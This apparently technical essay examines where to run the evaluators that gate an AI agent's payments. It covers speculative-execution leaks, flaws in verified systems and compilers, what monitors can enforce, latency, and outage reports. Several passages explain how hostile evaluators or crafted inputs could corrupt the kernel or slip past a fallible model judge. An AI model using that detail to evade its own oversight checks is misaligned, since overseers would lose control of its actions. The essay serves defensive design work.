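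For simple evaluators, a team can choose a policy language too weak to do much harm. If the language, like Amazon's Cedar, has no loops, no file access and no way to refer to memory, a malicious spending rule can return the wrong answer but cannot attack the kernel unless the interpreter has a bug. This protection lasts only while the language stays weak. eBPF grew out of a packet filter from the early 1990s that was also very limited, but after successive extensions it needs a verifier of more than 10,000 lines. Such a weak language is also impractical for writing a PDF parser or a fraud classifier.

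### What speculative execution reveals

Even correctly compiled code can leak secrets from the memory it shares. Processors save time by predicting the result of a check and running ahead before it finishes. Suppose the parser tries to read position i in its memory and i is too large. The processor may predict that the check will pass and load a byte of the kernel's memory, then discard the result when the check fails. The load still changes the processor's cache, and a hostile program can sometimes work out the byte by timing its later memory accesses. Researchers disclosed this class of attack, called *Spectre*, in January 2018.

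*Spectre Is Here to Stay* (McIlroy and colleagues, 2019), a paper by five Google engineers who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, concluded that untrusted code on current processors can read all the memory in its own address space and that no known software defence prevents this completely. Removing precise clocks didn't solve the problem, because an attacker can amplify a small timing difference until a crude clock can measure it. Chrome therefore stopped relying on its language runtime to keep websites' data apart, and in 2018 it began giving each site its own process for most desktop users. Firefox followed in 2021. OpenJDK also acknowledged that the Security Manager could not stop such attacks.

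Spectre is a much greater threat to secrecy than to verdicts. The processor discards writes from incorrect speculative execution, so a stored deny verdict remains unchanged. A hostile parser might read the other four verdicts and the details of other payments, but it couldn't change them this way. The danger to the decision is that the parser could read any signing keys or bank credentials in the kernel's memory. Moving them to another process removes most of that danger without moving the evaluators.

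The attacker also has to get the secret out. Cloudflare runs many customers' programs in shared processes, without precise clocks. In 2022, Schwarzl and colleagues showed that they could still leak data from one customer's program to another, at about 120 bits an hour, with the help of a remote server to measure time. They recommended moving suspicious programs into their own processes. The invoice parser would have no network connection and so no remote server. If it could send information only through its verdicts, each of the three possible answers would carry at most

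log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

and a 256-bit key would take at least 162 payments. A free-text reason with each verdict would carry far more, so a contained evaluator should return a fixed code.

Son argues that speculative execution attacks are less of a risk for Governed MCP because no other customer shares the machine, though Son doesn't claim to rule them out. This argument is incomplete because agents in Son's design run as WebAssembly under an operating system whose memory they shouldn't be able to read, and an attacker may want the kernel's own memory.

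### The same test for operating systems and hypervisors

In *Challenge*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant complained that critics were holding the author of a new Python sandbox to a higher standard than Apple or the developers of Linux. The complaint is fair, because isolation also fails, and attackers are sometimes the first to discover the failure.

In March 2025, Broadcom fixed three flaws in its VMware hypervisors that attackers were already exploiting. The worst let someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine run code on the host. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other systems, disclosed three flaws that could let a malicious container take over its host. The 2026 flaws in AMD's confidential virtual machines and in seL4's unverified support for x86 virtual machines are further examples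 of weaknesses in isolation mechanisms.

Speculative execution can leak data across these boundaries too. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich presented VMScape, an attack in which a virtual machine reads secrets from the host program that manages it. Linux's developers responded by clearing the processor's stored predictions. A separate address space limits what a hostile evaluator can read and gives the operating system a point at which to apply such defences, but it doesn't make leaks impossible.

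A language model that reads source code well is as useful for finding flaws in an operating system as in a WebAssembly engine. In 2025, the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a memory error in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network.

Which boundary is stronger depends on the code that a hijacked evaluator can reach. A PDF parser under a strict seccomp filter can't call Linux's file-sharing code, so an attacker there can't use Heelan's bug. A WebAssembly module with two imports has a similarly small attack surface, plus any errors the compiler has made in the module's own code. Advisory counts don't settle the comparison, because the Linux project has assigned thousands of vulnerability numbers a year since 2024, many for bugs that nobody has shown to be exploitable, while Wasmtime is a much smaller program and publishes far fewer.

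On this evidence, hiding parts of Python or JavaScript does not contain hostile code, and the people who built such sandboxes largely agree. WebAssembly is a serious boundary against a crafted PDF, but a less convincing one against an attacker who can choose the module's code. It also needs operating system protections to keep secrets in the same address space safe.

A team can also use both boundaries, as Firefox does, by putting the contained parser in a process of its own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker with code execution in an evaluator has a 5% chance of breaking either boundary. With the earlier figures, the yearly risk that a payment with two objectors gets through is

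one boundary: 0.01% + 4.9% × 0.05 ≈ 0.26%

both boundaries: 0.01% + 4.9% × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02%

The second figure assumes that the two failures are independent. This is reasonable for a compiler error and a bug in Linux, since an attacker needs a separate flaw for each, but less so for speculative execution, where a single processor weakness can undermine both barriers.

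## How far a proof about the core reaches

Suppose an engineer has found a boundary that holds, and the decision kernel behind it is small enough to verify. The engineer proves that if any stored verdict is deny, the kernel returns deny. The company would like to conclude that no payment goes out when an evaluator has objected. Four things have to be true for that conclusion to follow:

- The specification expresses what the company meant.
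- The code meets the specification.
- The compiler, the runtime and the hardware execute the code faithfully.
- Every payment passes through the kernel.

A proof about code shows only that the code meets its specification. The specification in Mashin's main theorem is so weak that a program can ignore a refusal and still satisfy it. The Unfireable Safety Kernel's Kani proof covers a function that never receives a payment. seL4's proofs assume that cache operations are correct, and that assumption has failed. In Governed MCP, some system calls never reach the gateway.

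The word "verified" doesn't always mean that a proof about the code exists. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records and limits agents' actions, as a verified kernel. But the paper assumes that PunkGo's code is correct and leaves machine-checked proof to future work.

### Where testers found bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides some of the best evidence on where these links break. The researchers examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, they read the code and specifications, then ran the servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked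 for it in the others.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified distributed systems. Eleven were in or beneath the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. None was in the distributed protocols, which are hard to get right. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, so the proofs had probably prevented real errors.

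Several of the 16 bugs have close equivalents in a payment system. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but didn't mark line breaks inside a client's text, so a client could hide a second command in the first. When Verdi couldn't open its saved data, it carried on as if none existed, so a temporary memory shortage could make it ignore earlier operations. A decision kernel with the same bug might treat an unreadable list of refusals as empty.

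IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable duplicate removal, and the program still passed verification. In a payment system, this could mean paying an invoice twice. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement, so two careful teams had read the same specification differently. IronFleet's build tool also misinterpreted the prover's output and reported that a program had passed if the prover crashed, even if the program was wrong.

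Fonseca and colleagues studied only three systems, all research prototypes. They concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed errors in compilers and operating systems.

Compilers allow a more direct comparison, because verified and unverified ones do the same job. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues presented Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

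One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers have proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six errors in CompCert's unverified front end that silently produced wrong code. One made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs occurred because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert produced numbers that didn't fit, and the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them.

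Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time, though every other compiler they tested had bugs there. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to cover more of the front end. These results suggest testing a decision kernel's code for decoding requests, loading policies and receiving verdicts at least as thoroughly as its proved combining rule.

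### How Amazon builds Cedar

Cedar, Amazon's open-source authorization language, is probably the closest widely used equivalent of a verified decision kernel. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids an action, and may add conditions. If *permits* and *forbids* are the sets of policies that a request satisfies, the engine's rule is

allow ⇔ permits ≠ ∅ and forbids = ∅

This is deny-overrides with refusal as the default. Cedar has no equivalent of a review verdict.

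*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar. One is a model of 1,673 lines in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. The developers proved seven properties of this model, including that a satisfied forbid policy always results in denial, that the order of policies doesn't matter and that every function finishes. Customers use the other, a separate program of 15,693 lines in Rust that no proof covers.

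Random testing checks whether the two versions agree. Every day, a test program generates millions of policies, sets of data and requests, and runs both versions on them. If the answers differ, at least one version is wrong. The parser has no Lean model, so the developers test general properties instead. For example, printing a policy and parsing it again should produce the same policy.

| Method | Bugs | Where |
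|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and its proofs | 4 | The validator, which checks policies before use |
| Comparing the Rust and Lean versions | 10 | 6 in authorization tests, 4 in validator tests |
| Testing properties of the Rust version | 11 | 6 in parser tests, 2 in formatter tests, 3 in validator tests |
| Bugs that random testing missed | 9 | 2 in the evaluator, 2 in the validator, 5 in parsers and programming interfaces |

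The last row includes an endless loop that the developers found in the validator through a proof. Some of the differences came from errors in the Lean model, such as rejecting a valid internet address. The most worrying bug for a payment system was one in the Rust evaluator that the tests missed. It affected the `in` operator, which policies use to check group membership. A policy that forbids payments to a group of sanctioned suppliers would depend on that operator.

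Amazon could have compiled the Lean model to C and used that instead of the Rust version. The model was faster in testing, typically taking 6 microseconds per decision compared with 10 for the Rust version. But Disselkoen and colleagues objected that few programmers know Lean, that the generated C is hard to debug and that an error in Lean's compiler could create a memory error. They also judged the tools for proving Rust code directly to be too limited. That judgement may be getting out of date, since *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and using AI systems to help prove it correct.

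Even a perfect engine can apply a mistaken policy. Suppose an administrator writes

`forbid (principal, action == Action::"Transfer", resource) when { context.ammount > 4000 };`

The request contains a field called `amount`, but none called `ammount`, so the condition causes an error. Cedar ignores policies that cause errors. If another policy permits transfers, the 40,000-euro payment goes through. The theorem about forbid policies still holds, because the request never satisfied this one. Cedar's validator catches the misspelling if the company gives it a list of valid fields, but it can't detect that an administrator typed 400,000 instead of 4,000.

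Engineers now use Cedar for agents. Amazon's AgentCore service can check an agent's tool calls against Cedar policies at a gateway, and Raghav and colleagues based part of their governance design on Cedar. Language models also write the policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions and tool descriptions into Cedar policies, with critics that check each draft. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses a verifier to guide a model's drafts. Such checks can find contradictions and invalid fields, but somebody still has to confirm that the policies express what the company wants.

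### Errors beneath programs proved in Lean

In 2026, testers found several errors in the software that runs Lean programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The tester removed the proofs so they wouldn't discourage an AI agent from looking for bugs, then had the agent attack the program. The agent ran the program about 106 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

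It did find one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, but numbers on a 64-bit machine start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. A crafted ZIP file of 156 bytes could claim that n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, which gives

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23 → 23

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read much more data into them. If a decision kernel written in Lean read an invoice this way, a supplier could corrupt the kernel's memory even though every theorem about its code remained true. Lean's developers fixed the error on 14 April, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026). The agent also crashed lean-zip through its archive parser, which nobody had verified.

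Compiled code can also behave differently from the definition a proof covers. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports this for a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely large starting position, Lean's definition gives an empty string, but the compiled function returned the whole string. A programmer could correctly prove that a check never forwards part of an account number, and the compiled program could still forward it.

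These errors don't affect Cedar's production engine, because Amazon uses the Rust version. That engine depends on Rust's compiler and libraries instead.

### Hostile code in the same process as Lean's kernel

Lean also provides evidence about untrusted code that shares a process with a verified or trusted core. Lean's proof-search programs, called *metaprograms*, normally run in the same process as the kernel that checks their results.

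In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that let a hostile metaprogram make Lean's kernel accept any statement as a theorem. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the attack worked only from inside the kernel's process, where such programs already had "other, blunter, ways" to get false proofs accepted. Lean's developers therefore didn't count it as a new kind of attack. For checking proofs that may be dishonest, they recommend a tool called comparator, which this bug didn't affect.

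People who build Lean, a leading proof assistant, don't expect its kernel to withstand hostile code in the same process. This weakens the argument from theorem provers for a shared runtime. It doesn't rule out every shared runtime, because Lean metaprograms can call native code and switch off some of the kernel's checks, while a WebAssembly module can do neither unless its host allows it.

A separate checker didn't always help either. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. The kernel had failed to check part of a definition, and *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) confirms that the bug also worked through comparator. nanoda didn't have that bug, but Kumar had also exploited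 a different one in nanoda. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented that this would keep happening.

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, meaning bugs that allow false proofs. Two of the five affected users of comparator. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes fixes released on 21 August for further soundness bugs and for a memory error that an attacker could have extended into a false proof.

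Lean 3's kernel never had a reported soundness bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024) attributes the soundness bugs in Lean 4's kernel to features that developers added for speed. A decision kernel could become less reliable in the same way if engineers keep adding kinds of evidence for it to check.

Cedar's developers wrote their own proofs and had no reason to cheat, so these bugs cast little doubt on Cedar's theorems. The bugs matter more for a decision kernel that accepts certificates from its evaluators, because an attacker who controls an evaluator can design a certificate to exploit them. Comparing an amount with a limit is much safer than checking arbitrary proofs.

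### What a monitor can enforce

Some policies can't serve as a specification for a decision kernel. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a policy. Such a monitor has information about only one execution, and only up to the current step.

Let σ be an execution, and let σ[1..i] be its first i steps. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if every execution σ that violates it has some step i such that

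σ[1..i] followed by τ violates the policy, for every continuation τ

The monitor has to stop a bad execution at some particular step. If an acceptable continuation existed from there, the monitor would also block acceptable behaviour. It can therefore enforce only policies whose violations happen at a definite moment and cannot be repaired later. Such policies are called *safety properties*.

"No payment above the limit without approval" is a safety property. Suppose the limit is 4,000 euros and p stands for a payment's number, amount and account. The kernel keeps a set A of unused approvals, which starts empty, and follows four rules:

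- When a manager approves p, add p to A.
- If the agent proposes p and the amount is at most 4,000 euros, allow it.
- If the amount is higher and p is in A, remove p from A and allow the payment.
- If the amount is higher and p is not in A, refuse.

The 40,000-euro payment fails if A is empty. If it had gone out without approval, a later approval wouldn't change that. Engineers can write this policy in a few lines and prove that their code follows it.

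The agent could still send ten payments of 4,000 euros each. The kernel would enforce the policy exactly as written, although the company probably meant to prevent this too. The company could add a rule that limits the total paid to each supplier in a month, and that rule would also be a safety property.

"The agent acts in the customer's interest" isn't a policy of this form. A payment that looks wasteful today may turn out well if the supplier delivers next month, so there may be no definite moment when the agent breaks the policy. An agent that never pays invoices also harms the customer, but after any number of steps it could still start paying. A 30-day deadline would create a definite moment of failure, but a monitor that can only stop the agent can't make it pay. Whether a price was fair may also depend on offers the agent never requested.

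A decision kernel is slightly more powerful than Schneider's monitor, because it can refuse one payment and let the agent continue. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors able to suppress or insert actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Such a monitor could send an overdue payment itself, but it would still need the customer's interest defined in terms of events it can observe.

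The company can replace the policy with one the kernel can enforce: no payment goes out unless the language-model judge has evaluated the customer's interest and returned "allow". This is a safety property, but it covers only the judge's answer, which may be wrong.

### A mistaken judge in a protected process

Suppose, as an illustration, that the judge allows a fraction e of the payments that would harm the customer, and that an attacker can change a fraction t of its correct denials to allow. If no other evaluator objects, the share of harmful payments that get through is

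e + (1 − e) × t

With e = 5% and t = 1%, the result is 5.95%. Perfect isolation reduces t to zero, which leaves 5%. Improving the judge to e = 2% while t stays at 1% gives 2.98%. In this example, the company gains more from improving the judge than from isolating it.

If an attacker takes control of the kernel's memory, t is 100% for any payment the attacker chooses, and the quality of the judge no longer matters. Running the evaluators in a separate process can therefore prevent an attacker from replacing a good verdict, but neither that separation nor a proof about the combining rule can correct a bad one.

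### What a shared runtime adds to the proof's assumptions

A proof about the combining rule, like Rajagopalan and Rao's security proof, assumes that hostile code cannot change the kernel's memory. The conditions for this assumption to hold depend on where the evaluators run.

In a shared runtime without containment, a proof about the core holds only if the evaluators' code never writes outside its own data. The proof may cover a few hundred lines, but its conclusion depends on a much larger amount of unverified code, including the invoice parser and every native library that the evaluators load.

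Containment replaces this assumption with narrower ones about the WebAssembly compiler and the functions the host gives each module. If the team uses a language's type system instead, it has to trust the compiler, the runtime and every native library to preserve that protection.

Separate processes add few assumptions about memory, because the proof usually relies on the operating system and the processor already. But they add code to encode and decode messages, and five of the eleven shim-layer bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found involved communication. WebAssembly modules need similar code. Either way, if every verdict has a fixed length and a fixed set of possible answers, the decoder can be small enough to include in the proof.

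## What each placement costs in delay and upkeep

A company may accept the security case for a boundary between the kernel and its evaluators but still reject the delay it adds to every action. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each call may need several verdicts. The company also has to keep the kernel and evaluators compatible, signed and up to date for years, which may well be a greater burden than the delay.

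### The cost of one crossing

Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, timed empty function calls while building RLBox, so their figures are almost entirely the time taken to cross the isolation boundary. They tested a software sandbox, Native Client, which is an older relative of WebAssembly, and a separate process that used shared memory and that the operating system woke for each call. Mi and colleagues (2019), in *SkyBridge*, timed a message and its reply on seL4. Weisse, Bertacco and Austin (2017), in *Regaining Lost Cycles with HotCalls*, timed calls into SGX enclaves.

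| Step | Time | Source | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function call | 0.02 µs | Narayan and colleagues, 2020 | Intel Skylake, about 4 GHz |
| Call into a software sandbox | 0.22 µs | Narayan and colleagues, 2020 | Intel Skylake, about 4 GHz |
| seL4 message and reply | 0.25 µs (986 cycles) | Mi and colleagues, 2019 | Intel Skylake, about 4 GHz |
| Call into an SGX enclave | 2–4 µs (8,200–17,000 cycles) | Weisse and colleagues, 2017 | Intel Skylake, about 4 GHz |
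| Call to a waiting process and back | 7.4 µs | Narayan and colleagues, 2020 | Intel Skylake, about 4 GHz |
| Local socket, there and back | 20 µs | Assumption for the example below | None |
| Rule check inside the process | 2.4 µs | fak's developers | Their own machine |
| New process for one check | 6.9 ms | fak's developers | Their own machine |
| Network round trip | 1–10 ms | Microsoft | Typical range, no machine named |
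| Language-model judgement | 332–556 ms | Son, 2026 | Hosted tests of three models |

The Skylake rows are roughly comparable, although fixes for Spectre and similar flaws have since slowed several of these crossings. The two fak rows are comparable with each other, but they include the check's own work. Son's figure is almost entirely model inference. The socket figure is the 7.4 microseconds that Narayan and colleagues measured plus an allowance for copying and system calls.

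Timing empty calls doesn't measure how fast code runs inside the sandbox. *Not So Fast* (Jangda et al., 2019) tested standard C and C++ benchmarks compiled to WebAssembly in two browsers and found them 45% to 55% slower on average than native code. Compilers have improved since, but some slowdown remains. If the invoice parser needs 20 milliseconds as native code, a 50% slowdown adds 10 milliseconds, while a local socket adds 0.02. For a heavy evaluator, WebAssembly can therefore add far more delay than a separate process.

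### A session of 1,000 evaluations

Suppose the accounts agent makes 200 tool calls in a session and all five evaluators check each one, which makes 1,000 evaluations. If one crossing takes time c, the added delay is

one after another: 1,000 × c

five at a time: 200 × c

The parallel figure assumes that each evaluator has a free processor core and that all five crossings take equally long.

| Placement | One after another | Five at a time |
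|---|---|---|
| Shared runtime, no containment | 0.02 ms | 0.004 ms |
| Shared runtime, software sandbox | 0.22 ms | 0.04 ms |
| seL4 partitions | 0.25 ms | Not available, because the proofs cover one core |
| SGX enclaves | 2–4 ms | 0.4–0.9 ms |
| Waiting processes, local socket | 20 ms | 4 ms |
| New process for each check | 6.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Services across a network | 1–10 s | 0.2–2 s |

The agent's model also takes time to choose each action, an assumed 3 seconds per tool call or 600 seconds for the session. Local sockets add about 0.003% to that time, a new process for every check adds a little over 1%, and network services add less than 2%. If the model were ten times faster, network services could add up to 17%, but local sockets would add only 0.03%.

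At Son's speeds, the language-model judge takes between 66 and 111 seconds to make its 200 judgements wherever it runs, which is 11% to 19% of the agent's inference time. A faster judge would save the company more time than any change of placement. If the evaluators ran in sequence in enclaves and every verdict carried a fresh attestation, the session would take 98 seconds longer, at the 98 milliseconds per attestation that Jin and colleagues measured.

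The delay from crossing the boundary matters most for small rules that run often. In Son's gateway, the rate-limit check takes 0.02 microseconds and the search for attack phrases takes 7.5. The rate-limit check would take about a thousand times as long if each call to it crossed a 20-microsecond socket. If one kernel serves many agents and handles 10,000 tool calls a second, five socket crossings per call could occupy a whole processor core, while a software sandbox would use about a hundredth of a core. Engineers can reduce this load by putting several small rules in one process and sending one message for all of them. A fault in one rule can then affect the others, which is acceptable if each rule is a few lines long and the same people wrote them all.

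When the evaluators run in parallel, the decision also waits for the slowest one. If each of the five is unusually slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is slow for 4.9% of payments.

### Istio and Mixer

Istio is a *service mesh*, a system that places a small proxy beside each program and routes the program's network traffic through it. Its early versions put policy checks in a separate service called Mixer, which the proxies called before each request. The proxies also sent Mixer *telemetry*, measurements of the traffic.

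Istio's *Mixer and the SPOF Myth* argued that a separate service would reduce delay, because the small proxies could keep some answers in a local cache and Mixer could hold a much larger cache for all of them. The design followed a system inside Google that had saved millions of dollars a month. The article also admitted that Mixer's designers had not yet done much performance work on it.

Istio's maintainers wrote in their 2020 roadmap that Mixer had necessarily added overhead because extensions had to run in another process. Google's *WebAssembly brings extensibility to network proxies* (2020) attributes the overhead to the extra network hops. Istio 1.5 moved the telemetry work into the proxies, and Istio (2020) reported that the 90th-percentile delay fell from 7 to 3.3 milliseconds. Processor use halved, to 0.55 virtual processors per 1,000 requests a second. Version 1.8 removed Mixer.

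These figures are limited evidence about evaluators because they describe a new telemetry system, and the maintainers published no separate figure for policy checks. Mixer was also usually a network service, so we can infer little from the comparison about a process on the same machine. The gain did not come from WebAssembly either. According to Istio's *Redefining extensibility in proxies*, the team had built the extensions into the proxy for speed and considered WebAssembly support too immature to be the default.

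The saving, though large for a proxy, would also be small for the agent. Cutting 3.7 milliseconds from each of the agent's 200 tool calls would save 0.74 seconds, or about 0.12% of the 600 seconds of inference. The same cut matters much more in a mesh that carries thousands of requests a second, most of them short.

Most of Mixer's policy checks, such as which program may call which, became rules inside the proxy, but others stayed outside. Istio's *Metrics and Logs FAQ* directs users of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general policy engine, to an interface through which the proxy queries an external service. Istio 1.9 made such external checks part of its ordinary policy language. Istio's *Better External Authorization* gives the reasons: some companies had in-house authorization systems that were hard to move, some wanted third-party products, and some needed rules that Istio's language could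 not express. An administrator can limit the external check to certain requests, and a request that passes it must still satisfy the proxy's own rules.

Running extensions inside the proxy had drawbacks too. Before WebAssembly, developers had to write them in C++, build them into the proxy and restart every copy to install a new version. WebAssembly removed most of that work but increased memory use. According to Istio's *Extensibility*, extensions in Lua, a small scripting language, use about a tenth as much memory as WebAssembly extensions, but WebAssembly gives each plugin its own sandbox.

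### Kubernetes admission policies

Kubernetes evolved similarly but kept both designs. Its central program, the API server, accepts or refuses each proposed change to the system. Administrators could add checks through *admission webhooks*, external services that the API server calls before accepting a change.

Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), a design proposal, added policies that run inside the API server. Administrators write them in the Common Expression Language (CEL), for example

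`object.spec.replicas <= params.maxReplicas`

which limits how many copies of a program may run. The proposal lists the drawbacks of webhooks as an extra network hop, the servers needed to host them, lower reliability and the work of running them. It expected the in-process policies to cause negligible delay and left the measurements for later. The feature became stable in version 1.30, and InfoQ (2026) reports that in-process policies that alter requests became stable in version 1.36.

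CEL was a cautious choice for a shared runtime. An earlier Kubernetes proposal, *KEP-2876*, judged CEL lightweight and safe enough to run in the API server, partly because only privileged users could add the expressions. The same reasoning would apply to the spending rule, but not to a PDF parser or a third-party package.

The maintainers wanted to replace most webhooks, but not all. They ruled out calls to external systems from the in-process policies, so a check that needs a live sanctions service would still need a webhook. Gatekeeper, a tool that applies OPA policies to Kubernetes, divides the work similarly. Its *Integration with Kubernetes Validating Admission Policy* describes an option to run CEL policies in the API server, while policies in Rego, OPA's own language, stay in the webhook. The Rego policies include some that compare a request with other objects in the system.

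External checks can handle heavy use if the operator pays for the machines. SUSE describes an installation that processes up to 300 requests a second with two groups of policy servers. Each group has 15 copies with four processor cores per copy, for a total of 120 cores. The policies that look up other information take about 500 milliseconds, so the network hop is a small part of their delay.

A mixed design avoids some calls. Under Kubernetes' *KEP-3716*, an expression inside the API server decides whether a request needs the webhook. A decision kernel could run the spending rule first and skip the other four evaluators if that rule returns deny, because under deny-overrides their results could not change the decision. Skipping them because a payment looks harmless is riskier, since the expression that decides this can let a payment through without the sanctions lookup. That expression therefore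 joins the trusted computing base and needs the same scrutiny as the combining rule.

### Versions, keys and debugging

An evaluator that runs separately from the kernel can use a different version of the message format. Suppose the company adds a currency field to its payment requests and updates the kernel before the spending rule. The old rule ignores the new field and reads 4,000 British pounds as 4,000 euros, which is within the limit for new suppliers, although 4,000 pounds is worth more. The evaluator should refuse requests in a format version it doesn't recognise. Putting the rule in the kernel's process avoids this mismatch, but large systems run several copies of the kernel and update them one at a time, so copies can run different versions during an update. KEP-3488 deals with the same problem inside the API server, where a policy may refer to a field that older copies don't have.

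With a shared runtime, adding a new fraud classifier may force the company to rebuild and restart the kernel. An isolated classifier can be released on its own schedule, but the company must manage those releases separately. Kubernetes (2022) notes that every webhook needs its own deployment, monitoring, and plans for upgrades and rollbacks. A company with five isolated evaluators has five sets of these to maintain.

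Evaluators connected to the kernel by private pipes need no keys for their verdicts. Across a network, they need certificates, which somebody has to replace when they expire. Enclaves add more work, because each rebuild changes the measurement, and somebody has to give the kernel the new value before it will accept a verdict. Dobrin and Chmiel's The Unfireable Safety Kernel describes a design that needs a lot of upkeep even without enclaves. The operator has to look after a private key, for example on a hardware token, and sign a list of releases, which a background program compares with the running software. The operator also has to recompile and redeploy the kernel to add an enforcement route. The steps that make unauthorised changes harder also slow every authorised change.

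Debugging is easier in a shared runtime at first. A programmer can follow one payment through the kernel and its evaluators with an ordinary debugger, whereas separate processes need a common request number and a tool that joins their logs. Istio's maintainers cited easier debugging when they merged several management components into one program in version 1.5. But a native memory error in a shared process may only show up later, in correct code. If each evaluator has its own process, the programmer at least knows which one to examine. Enclaves are harder still to debug, because production enclaves must have debugging switched off.

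### Re-verifying the core

Whenever an evaluator or one of its libraries changes in a shared runtime without containment, the team has to check again that no evaluator can write to the kernel's memory. In a hypothetical system with five evaluators that each change monthly, two-day reviews would take 120 working days a year. Reviewing a large PDF library in C would probably take longer than two days.

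With containment, the team can run an automatic check on each new module's machine code without redoing the kernel's proof. With separate processes or partitions, the team doesn't have to redo the proof as long as the message format and the combining rule stay the same. A kernel that checks certificates is more likely to need changes, because a new kind of evidence needs a new checker inside the verified core.

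Small changes to verified code can take a disproportionate amount of work. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a feature that affected less than 5% of the code but took about 17% of the original proof effort to re-verify, because it interacted with so much else. A decision kernel of a few hundred lines should take much less work to change, but the example is a good reason to keep evaluator-specific logic out of the kernel.

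Formal certification adds more work to each change. Under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that included the US protection profile for separation kernels, a certificate covers one version of a product. The developer has to analyse the effect of each later change, and a major change needs a new evaluation. If the certificate covers only the decision kernel and its boundary, the company can update the invoice parser without touching certified code. If the parser runs uncontained in the kernel's process, it is hard to justify treating it as outside the certified code to an evaluator from the certification body.

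Separation kernels do best on this count but are the hardest to staff. Few engineers have worked with seL4, and fewer can extend its proofs. The company may also need new hardware and drivers. Boeing's engineers made the change for the helicopter, but they had access to specialists and a military research budget. A company that runs web services would find the change much harder to justify.

The infrastructure team for GOV.UK, the British government's website, decided in August 2026 to keep Gatekeeper and its webhooks where possible, so that its engineers would have fewer languages to remember. In *Use of admission policy* (2026), the team acknowledges that in-process policies are faster and simpler to operate, and it makes an exception for checks that have to be fast.

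## What happens when an evaluator crashes, hangs or gives no answer

Where an evaluator runs also affects how far an ordinary bug spreads, even without an attack. Agent evaluators are too new to have a public record of failures at full scale, so the best evidence comes from operators' outage reports on older components that check requests or events against frequently changing rules, such as web firewalls, antivirus software and a cloud provider's policy checks. These components work much like evaluators, but their mistakes usually do less harm. A website can often survive one bad request, while a company may never recover a 40,000-euro transfer. The operators also wrote these reports because the outages were huge, so the reports are good evidence of how a fault spreads but not of how often evaluators fail.

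### Cloudflare's firewall rule, July 2019

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and checks it with a firewall. On 2 July 2019 it released a new firewall rule and within minutes lost about 80% of its traffic. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, traces the outage to the rule's regular expression, a pattern for matching text. The critical part amounted to

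`.*.*=.*`

which means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The matching program tried one way after another of dividing the text between the first two "anythings". For the text "x=" followed by n more x's, it took 23 steps when n = 1, 33 when n = 2, 45 when n = 3 and 555 when n = 20. These counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, so a text of 10,000 characters would take about 100 million steps.

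A few weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed the firewall's guard against such runaway matching. Cloudflare's tests checked which requests a rule blocked, but not how much processor time it used. Cloudflare released ordinary software in stages, but it sent firewall rules to every machine within seconds so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

Cloudflare's engineers ended the outage after 27 minutes by switching the firewall off worldwide. They had trouble reaching the switch because their login service depended on the failed network. Customers' sites then ran without the firewall for about 45 minutes until Cloudflare restored it, though its other protections still worked. Cloudflare also inspected all 3,868 firewall rules and planned staged releases and a matching program with a guaranteed time limit.

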